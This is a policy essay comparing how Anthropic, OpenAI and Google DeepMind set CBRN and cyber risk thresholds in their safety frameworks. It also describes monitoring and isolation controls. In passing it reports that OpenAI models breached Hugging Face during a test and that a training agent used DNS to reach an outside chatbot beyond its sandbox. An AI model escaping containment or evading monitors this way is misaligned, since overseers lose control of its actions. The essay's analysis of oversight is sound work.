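Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the company's right to revise its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he acknowledged that it was easy to get the impression that the policy was binding. This is a fair answer to the charge of a broken promise, but a weaker one to the worry about thresholds,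 because outsiders can rely little on a threshold that a company can move at any time, even if the company never hid its power to do so. Outsiders do rely on these frameworks, which GovAI notes have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Its policy page links marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the rewrite that changed the categories most.

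### OpenAI's announced revision

OpenAI has gone the longest without changing its list of categories, and it has now said that its framework is too narrow. On 18 August 2026 it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its two main reasons were that its own models had breached Hugging Face during a test in July and that early evidence suggested Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It promised to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and the environments they operate in. It named no new category and gave no date.

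The statement shows a change in what triggers safeguards. Under version 2, a model triggers them by reaching a threshold in one of the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI now also requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations, whenever these involve tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. This trigger depends on general capability rather than a specific domain. A second rule, which covers all use of Astra with tools, still depends on the cybersecurity category.

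The breach explains why OpenAI might want a trigger of the first kind. Constantin reported, citing chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that starts only after a finding in a particular domain has the same weakness, because it depends on the company making the right finding in time.

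In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that it was working on a framework to codify this. It treated full safety cases as an aspiration because it doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

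OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still covers the three categories from April 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The next day the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which follows a model from training to release in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

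日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI's protections change as a model moves from research to internal use to release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees use a model for real work and it has access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, OpenAI relies more on alignment, automated filters and monitoring. After release, it also investigates what users have done. The scheme is no longer organised by the familiar risk domains, though the filters still look for help with cyber attacks and biological weapons.

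This arrangement can catch behaviour far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, such as asking a chatbot for help, because a rule about where a model may connect still applies. On 20 September, an agent in a training task that involved search found a way through the environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to check three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

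If the next version of the Preparedness Framework takes this form, OpenAI might track misalignment as a separate category, which would raise the number of shared hazards in the convergence table to three. Or it might attach most of its safeguards to stages and general ability, in which case its categories would match the other companies' as well as before but determine fewer of its safeguards. No third version appears to have come out by early December 2026. On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for safety standards that developers would share.

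## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

All three companies have tracked biological weapons from the start, but they agree much less about the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons usually grouped with them as CBRN. Chemical weapons poison people, and biological weapons spread disease or use poisons that living things make. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons cause one.

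### Which of the four each company tracks

| Weapon | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Chemical | Tracked | Tracked, though biology tests decide the level | Tracked |
| Radiological | Not listed | Research Category | Tracked |
| Nuclear | Not listed | Research Category | Tracked |

OpenAI gives the fullest reasons for its choice, chiefly the secrecy and physical barriers around nuclear weapons. It still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about weapons and tests whether its models refuse them. The Research Category covers a model that would enable a radiological threat, or that would enable or greatly speed up a nuclear one without anyone noticing. In response, OpenAI might heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

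These reasons fit nuclear weapons much better than radiological devices, which need neither fissile material nor a secret design. OpenAI says only that the radiological risk is "related but distinct", that its nuclear work informs its radiological work, and that nuclear risks come first because they are probably far more severe. That explains the order of priority, but not why radiological threats fail the five criteria for tracking. The change drew little protest. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to other parts of the document but accepts this change because it considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats.

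Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy in February 2026 and, as GovAI points out, did not explain why in the policy. GovAI's researchers guess that the company now thinks these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe. For radiological devices, this could be a judgement about severity, since they mostly contaminate an area. For nuclear weapons, it can only be a judgement about likelihood, that a chatbot's help would rarely determine whether someone gets one. Both judgements are defensible, but Anthropic has not said which it holds.

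Google DeepMind, by contrast, widened its biosecurity domain to CBRN in February 2025. Its current framework doesn't explain why it covers all four types, beyond a general account of how it chooses domains. The framework's list of past versions includes the date of the February 2025 version but no description of it.

OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a separate list that names all four weapon types under one CBRN heading. It therefore differs from the Preparedness Framework on whether OpenAI covers nuclear risk, though OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

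### How OpenAI's thresholds changed

OpenAI's 2023 beta framework had four levels for CBRN. A model was Low if it was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and Medium if it meaningfully helped experts make a known weapon. It was High if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, make any CBRN threat. It was Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone at all make a known one, or use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process without people.

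Version 2 looks like a trimmed copy, with only High and Critical left. Three details changed in ways that matter:

- Helping an expert to develop a new but weaker threat was High in 2023. It now meets neither threshold, because High covers only known threats and Critical only highly dangerous new ones.
- Helping people with no training at all to make a known weapon was Critical. It is now High, since a model that can help them can certainly help people with a basic background.
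- The route for a model that does everything itself now covers only biological threats. A system that made a known chemical weapon unaided would no longer be Critical on that ground.

All three changes loosen the rule on a literal reading. The removal of the weaker new threat is the most surprising, because OpenAI had explained in 2023 that such a threat was "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats", against which vaccines and other defences would be weak or missing. Without that trigger, the framework gives less warning before a model becomes Critical. Readers tracing such changes will need to compare the texts themselves, since OpenAI's own changelog is incomplete, according to the commentary on version 2.

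Version 2 clarified the baseline for High by setting it at the tools available in 2021. The beta had referred more loosely to improved assistance.

### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic's threshold for people with modest skills has changed less. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the October 2024 text, which applied the threshold to a model that could significantly assist people with basic science backgrounds in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". Anthropic measured this assistance against the online resources available in 2023, and assumed attackers who had money and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. In version 2.2, it said it was unsure how to set a precise line. It kept a confidential list of specific capabilities that would call for stronger protection, which it planned to share with government AI institutes.

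The current version for non-novel weapons leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, states no baseline, and adds that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It also requires that a model help people deploy a weapon as well as make or obtain one. Version 2.2 joined these two conditions with "and" in its summary table but "or" in its appendix. A model that only helped someone acquire a weapon would therefore meet the appendix's wording but might not meet the table's.

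Anthropic's higher threshold has changed far more. The company added it in March 2025 as CBRN-4, to cover help to state weapons programmes, and has since revised both the type of actor and the scale of harm it describes.

| Wording | Who is helped | What the model must do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4, March 2025 | A moderately resourced state programme with expert teams | Substantially raise its ability to develop CBRN weapons | None stated |
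| Version 3.1, April 2026 | Threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Significantly help to make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| Version 3.3, May 2026, still in force | A well-resourced team | Replace the scarce specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, from design to release | Comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |

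In practice, Anthropic defined the CBRN-4 threshold as a model's ability to raise a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. Although the name also covers nuclear weapons, this definition gave no way to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold for them.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that removed the state programme from Anthropic's threshold, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached CBRN-4. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of such models within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development or doing something close to it. He also thought that the approach of such thresholds was distorting the company's risk assessments.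 GovAI describes the same pressure as an incentive for Anthropic not to declare that it had reached a threshold. This is a good argument against attaching impossible safeguards to a threshold, but a weaker one for changing who the threshold is about. Anthropic could have kept the state programme in the threshold and changed only the safeguards attached to it.

Anthropic's May 2026 rewording is harder to judge because it moves the threshold in both directions. A model now crosses the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes can use it to do what would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

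Under the wording Anthropic used in April, a model that made every stage of such a team's work somewhat faster might have counted as significant help even if the team still had to hire the specialist, provided the weapon was terrible enough. Since May, such a model does not count. A model that replaces the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 now crosses the threshold, which it would not have done in April because the harm had to go far beyond that pandemic.

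Which effect matters more depends on the order in which models gain abilities. Partial help usually comes before full replacement, so the new wording probably lets a model improve further before it crosses the threshold. In exchange, the threshold is more specific about the help required, which gives outsiders something more definite to argue about. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the change was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic called it a clarification and not a substantive revision in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. That understates the change, because two of the entry's five parts, the capability level and the scale of harm, changed in substance. The new wording took effect two days before Anthropic published that card, and thezvi's proposed higher bar for rule changes is meant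 to address this kind of timing.

### The current thresholds compared

| Threshold | Who is helped | Known or novel weapon | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Known | Serious potential for catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Novel | COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Known | More frequent chemical or biological terrorism |
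| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Highly dangerous and novel; a known, regulated biological threat also counts if the model works alone | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google DeepMind, TCL | Low to medium resourced actors | Either | Significant |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | Low to medium resourced actors | Either | Severe |

OpenAI's novice and Anthropic's science graduate have nearly the same basic training, and both thresholds concern known weapons. Google DeepMind describes its actors by resources and does not mention skill. A skilled chemist with little money is a low-resourced actor but not a novice, so a model that helps only such people could cross Google DeepMind's threshold while staying below OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons. OpenAI called roughly this kind of help Medium in 2023, but of the three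 companies, only Google DeepMind still covers it in its current wording.

The thresholds for skilled people also differ. OpenAI defines a novice but not an expert, and its Critical threshold does not require the expert to have a team or budget. A model that enabled a world-leading specialist to create something the specialist could not have made alone would be Critical at OpenAI. It might not cross Anthropic's threshold, because the team would already have the specialist whom the model is supposed to replace. A model that let new PhDs do without the specialist would cross Anthropic's threshold, and also OpenAI's if new PhDs count as experts.

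Scale of harm is the hardest of the three to compare, partly because the companies describe it in different parts of their frameworks. OpenAI's threshold for High gives no casualty figure. The next column of the table describes the harm as more likely and more frequent terror attacks, and the only numbers are in the framework's general definition of severe harm. OpenAI's Critical entry refers to the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A agents, which cause high mortality and spread easily.

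Anthropic's entry for non-novel weapons depends on the word "catastrophic", but hardly any known weapon in the hands of a few science graduates would meet the company's definition of that word. Karnofsky himself writes that help to novices is not among the highest-stakes harms. In practice, Anthropic therefore seems to apply the entry to smaller harms than its definition suggests. That is the safer error, but it makes the entry a poor guide to where the company would set its threshold.

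Google DeepMind's CCL requires help "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale", but it is unclear whether "severe scale" describes the attack or the additional expected harm. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the additional expected harm would be 10,000 × (0.01 − 0.001), or 90 deaths a year. The model would reach the CCL on the first reading, but might not on the second.

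The threshold for the TCL is instead a "material risk" of attacks at the lower scale. Without figures for the two scales, outsiders cannot tell which level a model has reached. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the GovAI team welcomes the new tier as good practice but asks the company to explain the difference. The request is fair, and one example on each side of the line would help a great deal.

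### Four cases

Four hypothetical attacks differ only in whether the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. In each, a small group with undergraduate science training and little money kills or gravely injures several thousand people, which it could not have done without a model's help.

| Weapon | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxin from a living organism | Non-novel entry, if the harm counts as catastrophic | High | CCL or TCL, depending on scale |
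| An industrial chemical | The same | High, if acquiring it counts as creating a threat | The same |
| A radiological device | No entry | Research Category only | The same |
| A modified known pathogen | Non-novel or novel entry, or neither | High if it still counts as known; possibly Critical if not | The same |

A toxin is a chemical made by a living thing, and some toxins fall under both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties. Each framework puts biological and chemical weapons under a single threshold, so this overlap would matter only if a model made a toxin by itself, because that route to OpenAI's Critical level covers only biological threats.

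An attack with an industrial chemical can be hard to classify, because a group might buy or steal a chemical that factories use every day and need the model only for planning. Anthropic's entry covers weapons that people "create/obtain", and Google DeepMind's domain includes the preparation and execution of an attack, but OpenAI's High threshold refers to enabling novices "to create" known threats. OpenAI would probably still apply the threshold, though the model's help might not count as meaningful if the same advice was easy to find with the tools of 2021.

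The companies differ on whether any threshold covers the radiological device. Anthropic could choose to assess the danger in a Risk Report, but nothing in the table requires it to. The example meets OpenAI's general threshold for severe harm, but OpenAI's framework would still not require it to hold back the model. Google DeepMind would have to act, and how strongly it had to act would depend on whether it judged the harm significant or severe.

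How Anthropic and OpenAI classify the modified pathogen depends on whether it is "novel", a word neither defines. If the change is slight, the pathogen is still a known threat and the case resembles the toxin. If the change makes it novel, OpenAI's High threshold no longer fits, since it covers known threats, and Critical does not literally fit either, since the group includes no expert. Critical would still cover a highly dangerous novel agent, because a model that can lead novices to such a weapon could presumably help an expert as well. Neither threshold would cover a novel agent of moderate danger. Anthropic's entry for novel weapons has a similar gap, as it begins at the scale of COVID-19, far above several thousand deaths. Google DeepMind avoids the problem because it does not consider whether the weapon is new.

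### One category or several

OpenAI's beta framework is the best source for the reasons for grouping, though it justifies the whole list of risks and not CBRN in particular. OpenAI grouped some risks for operational efficiency and to keep the list short. Grouping the CBRN weapons also means that a toxin, which could count as both chemical and biological, doesn't have to be assigned to one or the other. One set of filters and access controls can also guard against several of these weapons, and a company that tracks all four has to make a visible decision to stop tracking one.

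OpenAI kept its main categories apart because abilities in different domains "do not necessarily occur at the same rate", and because separate categories let specialists design their own tests and safeguards. Both reasons also apply within CBRN. OpenAI currently uses biology tests as the indicator for chemical weapons, which works only if a model's abilities in the two subjects rise together. The tests would miss a model that was unusually capable in chemistry. OpenAI justifies the practice by saying that biological threats are potentially more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that biology tests measure ability in chemistry.

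A stronger argument for separating biological and chemical weapons from radiological and nuclear ones is that attackers face different obstacles. OpenAI noted in 2023 that the material requirements for the first two are less demanding. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an attacker needs both knowledge and materials, and the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting each. A model raises the chance of having the knowledge from 10% to 80%. If the chance of getting the materials is 50%, success rises from 5% to 40%. If it is 1 in 10,000, success rises from 0.001% to 0.008%. The model multiplies the chance of success by eight in both cases, but adds 35 percentage points in the first and 0.007 in the second.

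Defenders of the combined category can argue that a threshold based on expected harm already accounts for the different obstacles to making each kind of weapon. Under Google DeepMind's wording, advice that cannot be used for lack of materials adds little expected harm, so it does not push a model past the threshold. In practice, though, applying the threshold means estimating the obstacles for each kind of weapon, so the company ends up making four assessments under one name. The size of the possible harm can also offset these obstacles, since even a tiny increase in the chance of a nuclear explosion may matter more than a larger increase in the chance of a small poisoning.

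Biologists can test for risk by watching volunteers work in an ordinary laboratory, but a nuclear evaluator needs access to classified knowledge. OpenAI's plans for responding to nuclear risk involve government agencies that have this access. If a company cannot check its own threshold, the threshold may reassure people without protecting them. But a company could still track nuclear risk by bringing in a government tester, and it could use different evaluators for different parts of one category. Google DeepMind tracks nuclear risk despite the secrecy, although its framework says only in general terms that it may engage governments and outside experts.

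The arguments for assessing each weapon separately seem stronger than those for giving each its own heading. A shared heading does little harm if the company publishes a finding for each weapon under it. Otherwise, the heading can suggest more testing than the company has done. Anthropic explains in a post about its work on biological risk that the first evaluations and safeguards for its most capable models concentrated on biological weapons because of the potential consequences. At the time, the threshold named all four types. On that account, the removal of the nuclear and radiological entries in 2026 partly brought the label into line with the practice.

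### What uplift trials can settle

An uplift trial directly tests whether a model helps people. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into groups, give one group the model and the other only the baseline tools, and compare how many complete a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. The companies use cheaper tests more often. OpenAI's automated questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release, including laboratory troubleshooting. They test a model's knowledge but do not establish whether a novice could act on it, so OpenAI includes laboratory studies by outside evaluators among the "deep dives" it can use to check the automated results.

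When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic science training make CBRN weapons. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. Those results meant the tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but they did not show that it was high. The company supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material, and called the results ambiguous. Karnofsky, probably referring to the same study, mentioned a well-resourced randomised controlled trial with results still to come, and said that after nine months the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. Neither account gives the number of volunteers, the tools the control group used or the success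 rates, so outsiders could not tell from them how large an effect the trial might have missed.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a trial detects any uplift. Suppose a hypothetical trial splits 300 science undergraduates into three groups of 100. Five succeed with the tools of 2021, twelve with the internet and chatbots of 2023, and twenty with the new model. Against the 2021 baseline, which OpenAI uses, the model adds 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 24, which is clear evidence of uplift. Against the 2023 baseline of Anthropic's earlier policy, it adds 8 points, with an interval from about −2 to 18, so the result could be due to chance.

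The older baselines are hard to reproduce in real trials, because volunteers cannot easily forget how to use current tools and search engines may now show answers written by AI. A control group with the ordinary internet of 2026 is therefore likely to have more help than any of the companies' stated baselines allow, which would make the measured uplift too small.

A trial with students can inform OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons, which both concern people with basic training. It can also inform the part of Google DeepMind's two CBRN levels that covers actors who lack both money and skill. It cannot distinguish between those two levels, because a trial with a harmless substitute does not measure how many people a real weapon would kill, which must be estimated separately.

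Student trials are poorly suited to testing either of the higher thresholds. To test Anthropic's novel-weapons entry directly, researchers would need well-funded teams of recent PhDs, a comparison with some of the few hundred specialists whom the model is supposed to replace, and a harmless task as hard as designing a new weapon. Testing OpenAI's Critical threshold requires experts and a similarly difficult task. A model can also meet that threshold by completing the whole process unaided, which researchers would need to test through a demonstration because there is no human to help. Student trials also provide no evidence about radiological and nuclear weapons.

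Anthropic also says that laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. If a trial finds that an older model gave substantial help, its more capable successors probably would too, unless their makers have added safeguards. But a finding of no help is weak evidence about a model released a year later. A short trial may also underestimate what an attacker could do with more time, and Anthropic's earlier policy allowed for up to a year of effort.

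How a company handles an unclear result therefore matters as much as the trial. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under version 3.4, it must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes the threshold has been crossed. The change has little effect for non-novel weapons, since the company has promised to keep its existing protections regardless. For novel weapons, where trials are least able to help, the company no longer automatically treats uncertainty as a crossing.

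## Cyber attacks

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyber attacks, Google DeepMind's has one, and Anthropic's capability table has no row for them. Cyber attacks are hard to categorise partly because the underlying skill has an ordinary, legal use. Very few jobs involve making nerve gas, but security engineers routinely look for the same software flaws that criminals look for.

### What the thresholds measure

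An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system is one whose owners have worked to make it difficult to break into.

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally ...". A model is Critical if it can find and build, without human intervention, working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if, given only a high-level goal, it can invent and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets.

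Google DeepMind has one Critical Capability Level for cyber, which covers a model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

| Threshold | How well defended the target is | What a person still does | Harm expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Reasonably hardened, or not stated | Little or nothing | More of the attacks that already happen |
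| OpenAI, Critical | Hardened, and in many critical systems | Nothing, or sets the goal | Catastrophe caused by a single actor |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Severe |

OpenAI's wording is about the target and the human's role, while Google DeepMind's is about the harm. A model that helps a skilled criminal gang at every stage, but needs the gang to direct it throughout, might stay below OpenAI's High level and still reach Google DeepMind's level if the gang could now do enough damage. Conversely, a model that breaks into hardened systems unaided is Critical under OpenAI's framework however few people would misuse it, whereas Google DeepMind would first have to estimate how many would.

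Google DeepMind's cyber levels used to describe the target and the human attacker too. Its first framework, in May 2024, had one level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and another for a model that let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. Version 2.0 kept the first level and redefined the second as a model that made high-impact attacks about ten times cheaper. By version 3.0, in September 2025, only the second level remained, and the present wording about expected harm had replaced the tenfold figure.

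The single level is simpler, but it leaves out the only number the domain had and the only mention of weak targets. Suppose a model runs 100,000 automated attacks on small firms, each causing $50,000 in damage, for a total of $5 billion. The model would have crossed the old automation level, but whether it crosses the current one depends on whether Google DeepMind considers $5 billion in damage severe.

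OpenAI's thresholds have a longer continuous history. The 2023 beta had a Medium level for models that made skilled operators much more productive, but version 2 removed it along with the other Medium levels. High became somewhat easier to reach because the targets changed from "hardened" to "reasonably hardened". The Critical wording hardly changed, so in 2026 OpenAI had to apply a threshold it had written almost three years earlier.

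### Anthropic's missing row

Anthropic came closest to setting a cyber threshold in the 2.x versions of its policy. Version 2.0 listed cyber operations among the capabilities that "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (October 2024). In version 2.2, Anthropic defined them as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider giving some users earlier access.

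Anthropic said it set no threshold because it did not yet know where the line should be or which safeguards should follow. It added that by the time models had these abilities, there might be evidence that stronger protection was unnecessary, for example because defenders were using the same abilities. For CBRN weapons, by contrast, it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

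Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the list of capabilities under investigation, which had included cyber operations. The table of current thresholds in version 3.4 has none for cyber attacks. The policy does not explain how Anthropic resolved the question of whether cyber operations needed a threshold.

Anthropic still tests for cyber capability and restricts it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, puts the cyber results in their own chapter, separate from the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger whom earlier sections call thezvi, shows the same division in the November card. The September card concludes that the model has reached the biology threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. For cyber, it can only make comparisons, such as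 that the two models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any Anthropic has released, so readers can't tell whether the increase crossed an important threshold.

Anthropic applies these restrictions by releasing one model in two forms. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released Fable to everyone in June, with safeguards that pass some queries, including risky cyber ones, to a less capable model. On average, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. By November, access had widened, and organisations could apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

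Anthropic therefore does much of what a threshold would require. But it could loosen its cyber safeguards without breaking or changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas OpenAI could not drop its own for a High model without breaking or rewriting its framework. A separate document, which sets out how Anthropic complies with California's law, does cover cyber offence. Cyber behaviour also affects evaluations under the policy indirectly. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low instead of very low, partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

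### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion.

That doubt was enough to trigger safeguards. OpenAI moved its more capable models into isolated test environments with tighter limits on network access and tools, and strengthened protection of their weights. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many workloads were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. After the Hugging Face breach,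 it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The large run restarted on 28 August.

This was less than the full halt that OpenAI prescribes for a Critical model. But OpenAI had not called Astra Critical, and its framework has no rule that unresolved doubt counts as reaching that level. The framework requires extra safeguards during development once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach it, and the August measures fit that rule reasonably well.

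On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a public test of building exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI made a private test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and also found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In work led by experts, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

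These results are stronger evidence of the depth of Astra's abilities than of their breadth. The threshold requires success in "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's summary is that Astra can do this "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than the threshold's "without human intervention", because a person could still guide some of the steps. OpenAI could therefore have argued that Astra was only High. It chose Critical even though this somewhat delayed the release, which counts against the suspicion that companies always read a threshold in their own favour.

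The designation never formally triggered the halt, because OpenAI declared in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release. OpenAI said that safeguards for a Critical model must cover malicious users and harmful actions the model takes on its own. These are aims, and an outsider could not use them to check whether safeguards meet a Critical standard.

In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model, and OpenAI relies on automated filters and account monitoring to catch those. It reserved Astra's advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, with defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber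 tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may also pause or stop other users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

### Whether cyber needs a threshold

Astra is good evidence for having a threshold. Because OpenAI had already defined Critical, it had to consider whether the test results met that definition as soon as they came in, and it had a reason to tell the public within a day. A company without a threshold can respond just as seriously, but it has to decide during a launch what level of ability matters, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has changed its standard.

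A threshold also matters because cyber capability can weaken a company's other protections. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the systems that a Critical model might help someone hack. Anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, including those against biological misuse.

The oldest objection, in Anthropic's version 2.2, is that defenders gain from the same ability. They plainly do, but whether their gains offset the attackers' depends a good deal on who gets the model first. In an invented example, 10,000 organisations use a program with a serious flaw, which defenders find on the day they get a new model. The maker issues a fix five days later, and after that 200 organisations install it each day. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders and need ten days to build an attack, 1,000 organisations will have the fix by then and 9,000 will be exposed.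 If attackers get the same model 50 days later, all 10,000 will have installed the fix before the attack is ready.

The benefits to defenders are a reason for staged access, and a threshold is one way to trigger it. Developers don't have to withhold a model from everyone when it crosses a threshold. OpenAI lists contributing to better policies and tools for cyber defence among its responses to a High rating in cybersecurity.

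Google DeepMind's version of the objection is that society adapts, so it recommends only moderately strong security for the weights of a model that crosses its cyber threshold. Google DeepMind still has a threshold, so the argument affects how much protection such a model should get, but does not settle whether to define a threshold.

Adaptation is also slow and costs money, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own proposals. In its June framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) calls for public investment in resilience to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. The company is paying for some of this itself, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers grants for fixing flaws in widely used projects and for automating such repairs. Hospitals that cannot afford to replace old equipment will benefit late, if at all.

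The objection thezvi acknowledged, that cyber attacks are not catastrophic enough, is harder to answer. Most conceivable attacks do fall short of Anthropic's bar. OpenAI's bar is much lower, so the two companies could agree on every fact and still disagree about the category. The best reply under Anthropic's bar is that a cyber attack can lead to something worse, such as the theft of a model that helps with novel weapons. Anthropic already accepts similar reasoning for misaligned systems, where the harm is sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

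The existing thresholds may also measure the wrong thing. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) argues that AI's help at every stage of an attack, which lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, is a greater danger than AI building exploits at scale. The cases in that report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the Mythos class. If Anthropic is right, much of the harm would occur before a model reached a threshold based on zero-days, such as the first route to OpenAI's Critical level. The criticism applies less to OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns scale. Either way, the argument is a reason to word thresholds carefully, but Anthropic has proposed no wording of its own.

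### A model that mostly helps defenders

A hypothetical model can read a program's source code, point out flaws and suggest repairs, but it can't write a working exploit. Security teams checking their own software make up 95% of its users.

OpenAI would probably rate a model that only finds flaws below High, because the second route to that rating requires both discovery and exploitation. However, the threshold's general phrase is about removing bottlenecks, so the model could still count if finding flaws was what held attackers back. Google DeepMind's answer depends on whether "additional expected harm" takes account of the harm that defenders prevent, which its framework does not specify. If the model added 30 billion dollars a year to the expected damage from attacks and prevented 50 billion, the additional harm would be 30 billion counting only the attackers' side, or minus 20 billion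 counting both. In the second case, the model could not reach the level. Anthropic has no threshold to apply, but in practice it allows everyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code.

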